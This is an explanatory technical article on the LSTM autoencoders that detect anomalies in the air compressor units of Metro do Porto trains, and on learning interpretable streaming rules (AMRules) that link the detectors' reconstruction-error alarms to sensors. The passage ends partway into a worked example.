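# Rules that describe a sequence autoencoder's reconstruction error and link its alarms to sensors

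## Sequence autoencoders, their alarms and the rules learned from them

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a much smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. A sequence autoencoder does this with data in time order, such as the pressures, temperatures and motor currents that a machine's sensors record every second. Engineers use it to monitor machines that rarely break. They train the network only on data from normal operation, so it learns to rebuild normal data well, and they treat a badly rebuilt stretch as a sign of unusual behaviour. The method is attractive mainly because it needs no examples of failures, and most operators have very few. Its main drawback is that the alarm is a single number with no explanation.

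One remedy is to train a second, simpler model consisting of a small set of if-then rules on the sensor readings. These rules approximate when the autoencoder reconstructs its input poorly, so an engineer can look up the rule that applies to an alarm and see which sensors it involves. Most work of this kind on sequence autoencoders concerns the air compressor units on the trains of Metro do Porto, the metro operator in Porto, Portugal.

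### How the network rebuilds a window

The input to a sequence autoencoder is a window, a stretch of consecutive sensor readings. The network's encoder turns the window into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns that list back into a window of the original length. The list is too short to hold a copy of the input, so the network has to use regularities in the training data, for example that pressure climbs steadily while a compressor runs. A window that breaks those regularities usually comes back distorted. *Lightweight Multi-Scale Anomaly Detection for Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) gives an unexpected spike, missing values and an unusual trend as typical cases.

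The usual building block is the long short-term memory (LSTM) network. It processes a sequence one time step at a time and carries forward an internal state that summarizes the readings so far. Learned gates control how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the new reading to add. *LSTM-based Encoder-Decoder for Multi-sensor Anomaly Detection* (Malhotra, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a detector whose encoder and decoder are both LSTMs. The encoder reads the window from start to end, and its final state becomes the decoder's starting state. The decoder then estimates the readings in reverse order, using each estimate as input for the next. Training adjusts both halves together to minimize the squared differences between normal windows and their reconstructions. The paper's networks had 40 to 90 LSTM units, and its windows contained 30 to 500 readings.

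Malhotra and colleagues reconstructed past readings rather than forecasting the next one because they had in mind machines such as earth diggers, where an operator changes the load at will and no sensor records the decision. Nobody can forecast such data well, but a model that processes the whole window can still detect whether the readings fit together. On an engine with unpredictable controls, their best forecasting detector reached a precision of 0.03 (the share of its flagged points that were abnormal), against 0.96 for the encoder-decoder. Forecasting did better on the predictable datasets.

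The design is now ten years old. Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, place recurrent networks like the LSTM in an early phase of deep learning for time series, before transformers, diffusion models and detectors adapted from large language models. But the older design is still used on real machines. Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi (2026), in *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems*, reviewed 68 studies and found that recurrent autoencoders, especially LSTM ones, dominate reconstruction-based monitoring of railway sensor signals. Bouketta, Niar and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-Signal Consistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection*, tested a door monitor with an LSTM encoder and decoder at its core on 4,960 door cycles from a passenger train in commercial service. The monitor adds two scores to the reconstruction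 error, one of which detects contradictory signals, such as a "locked" signal from a door that is still moving. Outside railways, *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) uses an LSTM autoencoder small enough to retrain every month without a graphics processor.

### From reconstruction error to alarm

The reconstruction error measures how badly the autoencoder has done on one window. For a window of $n$ values, with $x_i$ the actual value and $\hat{x}_i$ the rebuilt one, it is

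$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

Suppose a window holds three pressure readings, 8.0, 9.0 and 10.0 bar, and the autoencoder returns 8.1, 8.9 and 10.2. The differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, their squares are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, and the average of the squares, which is the reconstruction error, is 0.02. If a leak then makes the pressure fall, giving 8.0, 7.0 and 6.0, an autoencoder that was trained only on rising pressure might return 8.0, 8.5 and 9.0. The squared differences are now 0, 2.25 and 9, and the error is 3.75, almost two hundred times larger.

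With several sensors, the sum includes every sensor at every time step. Engineers therefore rescale each sensor's readings first, so that the sensor with the largest numerical range doesn't dominate the error. Squaring also gives large differences extra weight. In the second window, the last reading contributes 80% of the error. *Anomaly Detection for Electro-Hydrostatic Actuators using LSTM Autoencoder* (Afifi, Elhendawi and colleagues, 2026) averages the absolute differences instead, partly to limit the influence of occasional spikes. With this method, the last of the same three readings would contribute two thirds of the error.

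An alarm needs a threshold, and with so few failures on record the threshold has to come from errors on normal data. Gama, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events*, borrow a convention from the boxplot. Three quarters of the training errors lie below the third quartile, $Q_3$, and one quarter lie below the first, $Q_1$. The gap between the two is the interquartile range, IQR, and the threshold is

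$$\tau = Q_3 + 3\times \mathrm{IQR}$$

If the quartiles are 0.2 and 0.4, the threshold is 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.0. The other common threshold is the mean of the normal errors plus a multiple of their standard deviation. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiple of 2.5 for simulated aircraft engines. The quartile version has a practical advantage because a few odd windows in the supposedly normal data barely move the quartiles but raise both the mean and the standard deviation.

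Neither method of setting the threshold is guaranteed to work. In their railway survey, Bouketta and colleagues describe such thresholds as heuristic and warn that they may not carry over to other operating conditions or fleets. Gama and colleagues address this problem by using new windows that the detector classes as normal to update the threshold and retrain the network.

A single bad window is weak evidence, since a sensor glitch or a sudden change of load can produce one. Detectors therefore smooth their output. Jakobs, Veloso and Gama (2025), in *Interpretable Rules for Online Failure Prediction*, first reduce each window to $y_t = 1$ if its error exceeds the threshold and $y_t = 0$ otherwise, and then apply a low-pass filter, which damps quick changes:

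$$z_t = z_{t-1} + \alpha\,(y_t - z_{t-1})$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.15 and raise the alarm when $z_t$ passes 0.5. Starting from zero, one abnormal window raises $z_t$ to 0.15, and it falls again at the next normal window. Four abnormal windows in a row bring it to 0.48 and a fifth to 0.56, so the alarm requires five in a row. A new window arrives every five minutes, so smoothing delays the alarm by about twenty minutes. Sánchez and colleagues propose a cruder version of the same idea, which sends an alert only after five consecutive windows above the threshold.

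The word "detector" here covers the autoencoder, the threshold and the smoothing. Its alarm means only that the data are abnormal. Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, distinguish an anomaly (any significant deviation from the normal state) from a fault (a deviation outside what is permitted) and a failure (a fault that permanently disrupts the system's function). An autoencoder responds to anomalies. On the simplest of their engine datasets, Sánchez and colleagues' detector flagged 98% of the windows from the last tenth of engine life and only 3.4% of the healthy ones, but healthy windows are so much more common that four in five flagged windows were false alarms. The problem grows when normal operation keeps changing. At a cyclotron, where beam settings and targets vary, *Vanilla LSTM Predictive Maintenance Model for Scientific Research Facilities*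 (2026) found reconstruction error an unreliable sign of failure, and an LSTM trained on labelled failures did better. Autoencoders can also miss anomalies, because they sometimes reconstruct abnormal windows well.

### The Metro do Porto air production unit

The air production unit sits on the roof of the train and supplies compressed air to other parts of the train. Pashami and colleagues list four: the coupling system, the lubrication, the sandpits and the secondary suspension, which keeps the vehicle at the same height however many passengers are on board. There is no backup unit, so a failure takes the train out of service at once. *The MetroPT dataset for predictive maintenance* (Veloso, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) reports that faults in service caused more than 170 trips to be cancelled in 2017 alone.

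In normal operation, the compressor fills the air tanks, then stops taking in air while the clients draw the pressure down. When the pressure falls below 8.2 bar, it starts filling the tanks again. Gama and colleagues use one such compressor cycle as their window, while Jakobs and colleagues use fixed windows of 30 minutes.

Eight analogue sensors record continuous quantities and eight digital ones switch between zero and one. The maintenance teams chose them after analysing how the unit tends to fail. The table takes its descriptions of what each signal records from Veloso and colleagues, and the part of the unit each signal belongs to from Gama and colleagues. Engineers can use the second column to trace a sensor in a rule to a component in the workshop.

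| Signal | Part of the unit | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| TP2 | Compressor | Pressure at the compressor (bar) |
| TP3 | Air control panel | Pressure at the pneumatic panel (bar) |
| H1 | Air control panel | Valve that activates above 10.2 bar (bar) |
| DV pressure | Air dryer | Pressure drop when the drying towers discharge water (bar) |
| Reservoirs | Air control panel | Pressure in the air tanks (bar) |
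| Oil temperature | Compressor | Temperature of the compressor oil (°C) |
| Flowmeter | Air control panel | Air flow (m³/h) |
| Motor current | Compressor | About 0 A when off, 4 A when idling, 7 A under load |
| COMP | Control unit | 1 when the compressor takes in no air |
| DV electric | Control unit | 1 when the compressor works under load |
| Towers | Control unit | Which of the two towers is drying the air |
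| MPG | Control unit | Starts the compressor under load below 8.2 bar |
| LPS | Control unit | 1 when the pressure is below 7 bar |
| Pressure switch | Control unit | 1 when there is pressure on the pilot control valve |
| Oil level | Compressor | 1 when the oil is too low |
| Caudal impulses | Air control panel | Pulses from the flowmeter that indicate air flow |

LPS, the low-pressure signal, also triggers a warning on the driver's panel. This warning often comes too late to take the train off the line in an orderly way. The company wants at least two hours' notice before the train stops working.

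Veloso and colleagues document three failures from the first half of 2022, which show how different failures can look in the data. On 28 February, a pipe that feeds the brakes, suspension and other clients burst, and the pressure collapsed. On 23 March, a faulty pilot valve opened the air dryer's drain pipes while the compressor was running. The pressure dropped sharply and the driver got the low-pressure warning, but the valve then recovered and the train continued. On 30 May, the compressor began to leak oil. The driver had no oil warning, and the leak badly damaged the compressor's motor before the air pressure fell.

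The maintenance reports behind these dates are the only ground truth, and they are approximate. The report for the second failure covers 14:54 to 15:24, although the large pressure drops came between 12:00 and 14:00. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (2025) reverses two of the original paper's labels, assigning the February leak to the air dryer and the March leak to the clients. The original labels are safer to follow because the February maintenance report included a picture of the burst pipe.

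Three public datasets come from these units, and their similar names invite confusion.

| Dataset | Period | Rows | Sensor signals | Time between readings | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetroPT | January to June 2022 | 10,979,547 | 16 | 1 second | Two air leaks, one oil leak |
| MetroPT2 | 28 April to 28 July 2022 | 7,116,940 | 16 | 1 second | One air leak, one oil leak |
| MetroPT-3 | February to August 2020 | 1,516,948 | 15 | About 10 seconds | Four air leaks |

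The periods of the first two datasets overlap by about two months, yet their failure lists share no failures. They probably come from different trains, as Pashami and colleagues mention two instrumented vehicles. The *MetroPT2* record also contains the file from the original *MetroPT* record, so anyone who downloads it should check which file they have opened. The *MetroPT-3 Dataset* (2023), by Davari, Veloso and colleagues, lacks the flowmeter and defines H1 differently, as the pressure drop when a separator filter discharges, so a rule about H1 from one dataset may not mean the same thing in another. The description of *MetroPT-3* gives two sampling rates, one reading per second and one every ten seconds. *Causal Wavelet Residual Learning with Observation-Support Gating for Industrial Sensor Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports a median spacing of ten seconds in the data.

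Detection on this unit can work well. Jakobs and colleagues used an autoencoder with convolutional layers instead of LSTMs. It raised the alarm for the MetroPT2 air leak at 8:43, while the low-pressure signal came on at 11:26. For the oil leak, its alarm came more than two days before the signal, and it raised no false alarms. But the test period held only two failures, and Jakobs and colleagues appear to have chosen the threshold and the smoothing factor because those values gave a perfect score on that same period. It is unclear how well the same settings would work on another train.

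### Rules as an explanation of the alarm

Gama and colleagues retell a story well known in predictive maintenance. A train came into the workshop because of an alarm in its compressed air unit. The staff replaced the wrong part and sent the train back into service, but a few hours later it was back with the same problem. The alarm was correct, but it did not help the staff choose what to repair.

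A reconstruction error cannot give that help on its own. Thirty minutes of readings from fifteen sensors, one per second, come to 27,000 numbers, and the detector reduces them to one. The same error of 3.75 could come from a large miss on one pressure sensor or from moderate misses on ten sensors at once. Splitting the error by sensor can mislead, because the encoder combines all the sensors' readings into one short list of numbers, so an odd reading on one sensor may spoil the reconstruction of another.

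A rule states the connection in a form that a person can check. It consists of one or more conditions joined by "and", followed by an output. An invented example would be:

*If oil temperature is above 72 and motor current is above 6, then the reconstruction error is 3.1.*

Each condition tests one quantity. The rule's coverage is the set of inputs that satisfy all its conditions. The output can be a predicted error, as in the example, or a label such as "alarm". Several rules form a rule set, which needs a convention for inputs that more than one rule covers. In an ordered set, only the first matching rule applies, whereas in an unordered set, all matching rules apply and the learner combines their outputs, for instance by averaging.

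If each quantity is an axis, every input is a point. The high-error region is the set of points whose error exceeds the alarm threshold, and its boundary can be irregular, depending on the network. A rule marks out a box with straight sides. Learning rules for an autoencoder means covering the high-error region with a few such boxes. Using more boxes fits the region more closely but makes the list of rules longer to read.

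A rule set learned from the autoencoder's output is a surrogate, an interpretable model that imitates another model. Its fidelity is how closely it matches that model. A surrogate with high fidelity can still be wrong about the machine, because it reproduces the autoencoder's false alarms, such as one raised by an unusual but harmless load. The entire rule set is a global explanation, a description of the conditions under which the detector reports high errors. The rule or rules that cover one alarm are its local explanation. Gama and colleagues intend local explanations for the workshop staff who must repair the train, and global ones for the engineers and managers who want to know which components are prone to fail.

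Instead of producing rules, popular methods such as SHAP and LIME score each input by its contribution to the output. Jakobs and colleagues object that it is often unclear how to interpret such scores, and that most of these methods assume the inputs are independent of one another, which sensor readings over time are not. They prefer rules, provided the rules are short and use quantities that mean something to the reader.

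The task has three parts. The first is to learn the rules, which is difficult because high reconstruction errors are rare, so a learner that minimizes its average mistake can do well overall while predicting them poorly. Gama and colleagues learn the rules while the detector is running, with a rule learner that works beside the autoencoder. The second part is to match the rules to an alarm, which is hard when several rules cover the same window or none does. The third is to check fidelity by comparing the rules' output with the detector's on the same data. Maintenance reports cannot be used for this check because they record what happened to the compressor, not how the autoencoder responded to it.

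## Turning sensor windows into quantities that a rule can test

Before a learner can produce rules, someone has to choose the quantities that the conditions may test. Raw readings work badly for this. A 30-minute window from all sixteen sensors holds 28,800 of them, and a rule could test any one, for example "if reading 917 of the oil temperature is above 72". Reading 917 comes 15 minutes and 17 seconds into the window, a position that means nothing to an engineer because the windows start at arbitrary moments. Jakobs and colleagues start a new window every five minutes, so reading 917 of one window is reading 617 of the next. The compressor may be filling the tanks at reading 917 in one window and idling in another.

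Some methods still use raw readings. In *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) write rules in which each condition requires one sensor's reading at one time step to lie within an interval. They keep only the most influential time steps, selected with scores from methods such as SHAP and LIME, and draw the intervals over a plot of the signal. The plot helps explain a single recording, but on a compressor whose windows start at arbitrary moments, such a rule would rarely apply to the next alarm.

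The alternative is to replace the window with a shorter list of named quantities. Every such list discards some information, and this loss limits how closely the rules can follow the autoencoder.

### One second of readings at a time

The simplest option is to treat each second, rather than the whole window, as a training example with one value per sensor. A condition such as "oil temperature above 68.4" is then easy to read and applies at any time of day. But a single second of data does not show whether the pressure is rising or falling, or how long the motor has been running.

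Queiroz (2023), in a master's thesis that is also titled *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, learned rules of this kind for an LSTM autoencoder on the eight analogue sensors. One minute of the MetroPT2 air leak received three different rules:

| Part of the minute | Conditions |
|---|---|
| First 26 seconds | TP3 at most 8.9 and flowmeter at most 19.9 |
| Seconds 26 to 38 | Flowmeter at most 19.2 and motor current above 0 |
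| Remaining seconds | Flowmeter above 30.9 and at most 31.3 |

At second 26 the motor current rose from about zero to 4.8 A, close to its usual idling level. The explanation changed because the motor had switched on, although the leak continued for hours. A mechanic who looked up the alarm at two moments in the same minute could get different sensors to check.

Queiroz's detector appears to have produced an error for every second, so each training example had its own target. The approach fits worse when the error belongs to a whole window. Suppose a leak begins twenty minutes into a 30-minute window, and the window's error is 3.75. The rule learner receives 1,800 examples with the target 3.75, although 1,200 of them come from before the leak. Suppose it also receives ten normal windows with an error of 0.02, whose readings look just like those 1,200. The single prediction with the smallest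 squared error for a normal-looking second is then

$$\frac{18{,}000\times 0.02+1{,}200\times 3.75}{19{,}200}\approx 0.25$$

This is more than ten times too high for the normal windows and far too low for the window with the leak. Overlap adds to the confusion because a new 30-minute window starts every five minutes, so each second belongs to six windows and can appear in the training data with six different errors.

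An engineer could instead compute an error for each second by averaging the squared differences across the sensors. That would give each example its own target, but the autoencoder would still have used the rest of the window to rebuild that second. It might rebuild a pressure of 9 bar well during a steady climb and badly during a sudden fall. Two identical seconds would then have different errors, and no rule about a single second could tell them apart.

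*Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) suggests how much the past can matter, though its detector is not an autoencoder. It compares data from industrial control systems with the constraints of a digital twin, a software model of the plant. A version that checked the constraints at single instants detected no events. A version with memory, which considered whether deviations persisted, detected 65.5% of the events in one of the two datasets and did less well on the other.

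### Compressor cycles

Gama and colleagues base their quantities on the compressor cycle, which runs from one drop of the COMP signal to 0 until the next. They divide the filling phase into two bins, B1 and B2, and the emptying phase into five, B3 to B7. For each cycle they compute:

- the seven bins for TP2, TP3, H1, the flowmeter and the motor current
- the minimum and maximum of the oil temperature, DV pressure and reservoir pressure
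- the number of ones for each of the eight digital sensors
- the compressor's run time and idle time

With one value per bin, this makes 35 + 6 + 8 + 2 = 51 numbers.

A name such as B3_TP2 combines a phase and a sensor. TP2 is the pressure at the compressor and B3 is the first bin of the emptying phase, so B3_TP2 describes the compressor pressure just after filling stops. Suppose the tanks take two minutes to fill and ten to empty, and the bins divide each phase evenly. B3 then covers minutes two to four of the cycle. If the next cycle empties in five minutes, B3 covers only one minute, but it still marks the same stage of the compressor's work, which reading 917 did not.

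The feature names are less clear in practice. Gama and colleagues do not say which number a bin holds. Jakobs and colleagues, who describe the same features, mention the mean, minimum and maximum. Some names in the printed rules, such as MA1_Oil, are missing from the feature list. The thresholds also seem to be rescaled, since one condition requires a maximum oil temperature above 0.9, which is implausible in degrees Celsius. If 0 stands for the average and 1 for one standard deviation above it, an engineer can convert the threshold back. With an average of 64 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C, 0.9 would mean 67.6 °C. A rule meant for the workshop should give the converted figure.

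Jakobs and colleagues criticize these rules for using single seconds of raw data, but the printed rules refer to cycle bins instead.

Cycle features lose the order of events within a bin, and the counts for digital sensors also lose the number of times a sensor switched. A count of 300 ones may come from a valve that stayed open for five minutes or from one that opened 150 times for two seconds each, and an engineer would probably want to inspect the second valve.

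The cycle can also be a poor unit. Ribeiro, Gama and colleagues (2024), in *Online Anomaly Explanation*, point out that a failure may contain so few cycles that smoothing suppresses the alarm. In other cases a single cycle may last until the train breaks down. A large leak could cause such a long cycle, because the compressor would keep pumping without reaching the pressure at which it stops. The cycle's features are complete only when the cycle ends, so the warning would come too late. The paper gives fixed 30-minute windows as the alternative.

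### Summaries of a whole window

Fixed windows do not line up with the compressor's phases, so Jakobs and colleagues summarize each sensor over the whole half hour. They compute its minimum, maximum, mean and variance, which reduces 28,800 numbers from sixteen sensors to 64, or 60 after they leave out the low-pressure signal. A condition on one of these numbers is easy to put into words. For example, "Flowmeter maximum above 16" means that the air flow exceeded 16 m³/h at some point in the half hour. Jakobs and colleagues found very short rules with these summaries.

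Some of the 64 numbers are redundant. For a digital sensor that is 1 for a share $p$ of the window, the mean is $p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. The minimum is 0 unless $p$ is 1, and the maximum is 1 unless $p$ is 0. The mean determines the other three, so the eight digital sensors contribute eight useful numbers instead of 32.

Minimum and maximum have a different weakness: a single reading can set them. If the autoencoder completely fails to rebuild a one-second spike of ten standard deviations, the spike adds only 100 / 28,800, or about 0.003, to the window's reconstruction error, but it moves the maximum by the full ten. A rule about the maximum may therefore cover windows that the autoencoder rebuilds well.

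The most serious loss is the order of the readings. The two invented series below contain the same five pressures in different orders, so all four summaries are identical. Suppose an autoencoder trained on steady climbs returns the same climb for both series.

| Series | Readings (bar) | Minimum | Maximum | Mean | Variance | Rebuilt readings (bar) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 8.0, 8.5, 9.0, 9.5, 10.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 8.1, 8.6, 9.0, 9.4, 9.9 | 0.008 |
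| Jumping | 8.0, 10.0, 8.5, 9.5, 9.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 8.1, 8.6, 9.0, 9.4, 9.9 | 0.608 |

The second error is 76 times the first. With an alarm threshold of 0.1, only the jumping series lies in the high-error region. But every rule that uses only these summaries covers either both series or neither, so it must be wrong about one of them, no matter how much training data there is.

How much this matters depends on the autoencoder's input. In Jakobs and colleagues' system, the autoencoder receives the full window and only the rule learner works with summaries, so the detector can respond to patterns that the rules cannot express. Gama and colleagues give the autoencoder and the rule learner the same input features. Their rules can in principle match the detector closely, but both the rules and the detector will miss a fault that changes only the order of readings within a bin.

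Extra quantities can recover some of the information about the order of the readings. A straight line fitted to the steady series rises by 0.5 bar per reading, and one fitted to the jumping series rises by 0.15. The average step between neighbouring readings is 0.5 bar in the steady series and 1.25 in the jumping one, so the condition "average step above 1" would separate them. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance* (García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, 2025) adds a frequency feature to the average, standard deviation and three quartiles of each analogue sensor on the Metro do Porto compressor. It computes all six over sliding windows of four lengths, which makes 24 quantities per sensor and 192 for the eight analogue sensors. The paper uses these features in a classifier trained on labelled failures, but a rule learner could use them too.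 Frequency features would not distinguish a rise from the same readings in reverse order, because reversing a series does not change the strength of any frequency in it.

Bloem, Maderbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Specifications with Data-Driven Signal Analysis*, choose the quantities before they train the autoencoder. They monitor a voltage regulator, a circuit that should return to a steady output after a disturbance. An engineer writes a timed pattern that picks out the stretch of signal that matters, such as the settling period. Software computes named features on that stretch, including its slope, how far the readings stray from a straight line, and how strongly one frequency dominates. The autoencoder receives only these features. Bloem and colleagues do not learn rules from its error, but such rules would test the same quantities the detector uses, and an engineer would already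 know what each one means. The method requires someone to know in advance which part of the signal to examine.

### Conditions that keep time

Instead of adding more summaries, one can let the condition itself refer to time. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such conditions. Its main operators are "eventually" (true at some point in an interval), "globally" (true throughout it) and "until" (one condition holds until another becomes true). For a 30-minute window with pressure $p$, the formula

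$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,1740]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,60]}\,(p<8)$$

means that at some moment in the first 1,740 seconds the pressure drops below 8 bar and stays there for the next 60 seconds. Sixty separate one-second dips would not satisfy it, even if they gave the same minimum and mean.

A formula also has a robustness, the margin by which it holds or fails. If the highest pressure over 60 seconds is 7.4 bar, "below 8 bar throughout" holds with a margin of 0.6 bar. If the highest pressure is 8.3 bar, the formula fails and the margin is −0.3 bar.

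Ferfoglia, Saveri and colleagues (2024), in *ECATS*, built a neural classifier that uses such formulas as its intermediate concepts. It averaged 96.5% accuracy on 200 single-signal recordings of a train's cruise control. Its formula for the anomalous class was that the signal does not stay at or below 28.7 throughout the interval from 0 to 24. This means that the signal's maximum over that interval is above 28.7, so a plain summary of a well-chosen interval would have worked just as well. In one explanation, the original threshold was 37.3, which made the formula true of every recording. Ferfoglia and colleagues later lowered it so that people could understand the result.

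Other methods search for a formula that separates two groups of recordings. *Bridging Logic and Learning* (2025) scores each candidate $\varphi$ by

$$G(\varphi)=\frac{\mu_p-\mu_n}{\sigma_p+\sigma_n}$$

where $\mu_p$ and $\mu_n$ are the average margins on the regular and the anomalous recordings, and $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_n$ are the standard deviations. A formula with average margins of 2 and −1 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1 scores 3 / 1.5 = 2. A high score requires margins that lie far apart and vary little within each group.

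Shapelets, which are short, characteristic pieces of a time series, keep order in a different way. *Shapelet-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Multivariate Time Series* (2022) measures the distance from a shapelet to a series by sliding the shapelet along the series and keeping the smallest distance to any stretch of the same length. Take the drop (10.0, 8.5) as the shapelet. The jumping series contains it exactly, so the distance is 0. In the steady series the closest pair is (9.0, 9.5), at a distance of $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx 1.41$. The condition "distance to the drop below 1" therefore separates the two series, wherever in the window the drop occurs. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) builds a small decision tree from two such distances to classify electricity demand in Italy. Readers of a shapelet rule need a picture of the shapelet, because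 the distance alone means little.

No published work appears to use either temporal logic or shapelets to explain an autoencoder's reconstruction error. *ShapeX* (2025) uses shapelets to explain trained classifiers. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) explains an autoencoder with counterfactuals, which show how an abnormal window would have to change to count as normal. It also reports that very little work explains anomaly detection in time series.

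There seems to be no technical obstacle to learning temporal formulas from an autoencoder's alarms. *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data* (2017) learns formulas from recordings labelled good or bad. The labels can come from human experts or another method, so the alarms could supply them. The learned formula would describe what sets off the detector, and it could include conditions on duration that window summaries cannot express.

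## Learning rules that predict the reconstruction error as data arrive

A rule learner needs training examples with known answers. Maintenance reports supply very few, but the autoencoder produces a reconstruction error for every window. A learner can take the named quantities as input and this error as its target, so nobody has to label the data.

### Two layers side by side

Ribeiro and colleagues presented this design at a workshop in 2022. A journal article, *From fault detection to anomaly explanation* by Gama, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), followed. The design has a detection layer (the autoencoder and its threshold) and an explanation layer (the rule learner), and both run while the machine is operating. In the neuro-symbolic paper by Gama and colleagues, the system handles each new input in three steps:

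1. The autoencoder gives the input a reconstruction error $y$.
2. The rule learner updates its rules with the pair $(X, y)$, where $X$ is the list of input quantities.
3. If $y$ sets off an alarm, the system prints the rule or rules that cover $X$.

The rule learner doesn't use the network's internals, so engineers can replace the autoencoder and keep the rest of the system. In a later experiment on the MetroPT2 data, Ribeiro and colleagues paired the same rule learner with three autoencoders, all of which detected both failures. The LSTM version raised no false alarms, but it detected the air leak only after the low-pressure signal. A convolutional version detected both failures early but raised two false alarms. Only the third, which was trained against a second network, gave two hours' warning without false alarms.

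The rule learner is Adaptive Model Rules (AMRules), which the 2016 article *Adaptive model rules from high-speed data streams* presents as the first rule learner for predicting numbers from a data stream. It is fast because it uses each example once and then discards it. Vu, De Francisci Morales and colleagues report more than 30,000 examples per second on nine small machines in *Distributed Adaptive Model Rules for Mining Big Data Streams*.

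A compressor doesn't need that speed. Ribeiro and colleagues' training month contained 8,674 windows of 60 quantities each, or about 520,000 numbers. An ordinary learner could keep them all in memory and go through them repeatedly. Gama and colleagues give a practical reason for choosing AMRules, that it is included in River, a Python library for data streams. A better argument for a stream learner is that the compressor and the autoencoder both change over time, so the rules have to change too.

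### The default rule and its statistics

AMRules starts with only a default rule, which has no conditions and therefore covers every input. According to *Large-Scale Learning from Data Streams with Apache SAMOA* (2018), every other rule has a list of conditions, an output, and statistics about the examples it has covered. AMRules uses each new example to update the statistics of the rules that cover it, or those of the default rule if no other rule covers it.

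AMRules periodically checks whether to expand a rule by adding one condition. Gama and colleagues set the interval to 100 examples. When the default rule expands, it becomes an ordinary rule with one condition, and AMRules creates a new default rule for the inputs that are still uncovered. When an ordinary rule expands, it covers fewer inputs.

To choose a condition, AMRules needs to know how the errors differ on the two sides of each possible threshold. It does not need the old examples for this. For a candidate such as "flowmeter maximum at most 15", it is enough to store, on each side, the number of examples, the sum of their errors and the sum of their squared errors. The variance on one side is then

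$$\mathrm{var}=\frac{\sum y_i^2}{n}-\left(\frac{\sum y_i}{n}\right)^2$$

Every distinct value of a quantity could serve as a threshold, so the list of candidates can be long. Gama and colleagues use a version that truncates the values first, which probably explains why the thresholds in their printed rules, such as 7.9 and 0.9, have only one decimal place.

### Scoring a split

Duarte and Gama (2014), in *Ensembles of Adaptive Model Rules from High-Speed Data Streams*, give the score for splitting on quantity $X_j$ at threshold $v$. It is the variance reduction,

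$$VR(X_j,v)=\mathrm{var}(E)-\frac{|E_L|}{|E|}\mathrm{var}(E_L)-\frac{|E_R|}{|E|}\mathrm{var}(E_R)$$

where $E$ is the set of examples the rule has covered since its last expansion, $E_L$ contains those with $X_j\le v$, and $E_R$ contains the others. The score is high if the errors on each side are similar to one another, however much the two sides differ. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2019), in *TSK-Streams*, show that the two subtracted terms together equal the mean squared error of a model that predicts the average on each side. Choosing the split with the largest variance reduction is therefore the same as choosing the one with the smallest squared error.

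### When a split is safe

The best-scoring split after 100 examples may owe its lead to chance. AMRules therefore divides the second-best score by the best one, which gives a ratio $r$ between 0 and 1, and expands the rule only if $r$ is clearly below 1. The margin comes from the Hoeffding bound,

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{R^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $R$ is the range of the variable (1 for a ratio), and $\delta$ is the accepted risk. If the variable stays within its range, the probability that its true mean exceeds the average of $n$ independent observations by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $\delta$. The rule expands if $r+\epsilon<1$.

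Gama and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.05. With 100 examples,

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{200}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{3.00}{200}}\approx 0.12$$

so the second-best split must score below about 0.88 of the best. This setting is lenient. According to OpenML, a public catalogue of datasets and algorithms, the default in MOA, a Java toolkit for data streams, is $\delta=10^{-7}$. The table compares the two.

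| Examples | Ratio must be below, $\delta=0.05$ | Ratio must be below, $\delta=10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 200 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Splits on two sensors that measure nearly the same thing, such as the pressure at the panel and in the tanks, can have almost equal scores no matter how many examples arrive. AMRules therefore has a second threshold, $\tau$, and takes the best split once $\epsilon$ falls below $\tau$, even if its lead is tiny. With $\tau=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, this happens at 600 examples. The choice of sensor then means little, because another stretch of data could have produced a rule about the other one.

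The bound offers less protection than its formula suggests. Mastelini (2022), one of the researchers behind the Porto system, calls it a heuristic in his teaching notes on River. The bound assumes an average of independent observations, but a ratio of two variance reductions is not such an average, and overlapping windows are not independent. When a 30-minute window starts every five minutes, 100 windows span less than nine hours, enough for only about 17 windows without overlap. With $n=17$, $\epsilon$ is 0.30, and the ratio would have to be below 0.70.

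When windows arrive every five minutes, a rule learner that attempts a split every 100 windows waits 8 hours and 20 minutes between attempts. In Jakobs and colleagues' test on the MetroPT2 air leak, only 2 hours and 43 minutes passed between the alarm and the low-pressure signal, enough for about 33 windows. The learner might not attempt a split in that time, and its explanation would then have to come from rules it had learned before the leak.

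### One expansion by hand

In this invented example, AMRules tries to expand the default rule after ten windows instead of 100. Each window has two quantities.

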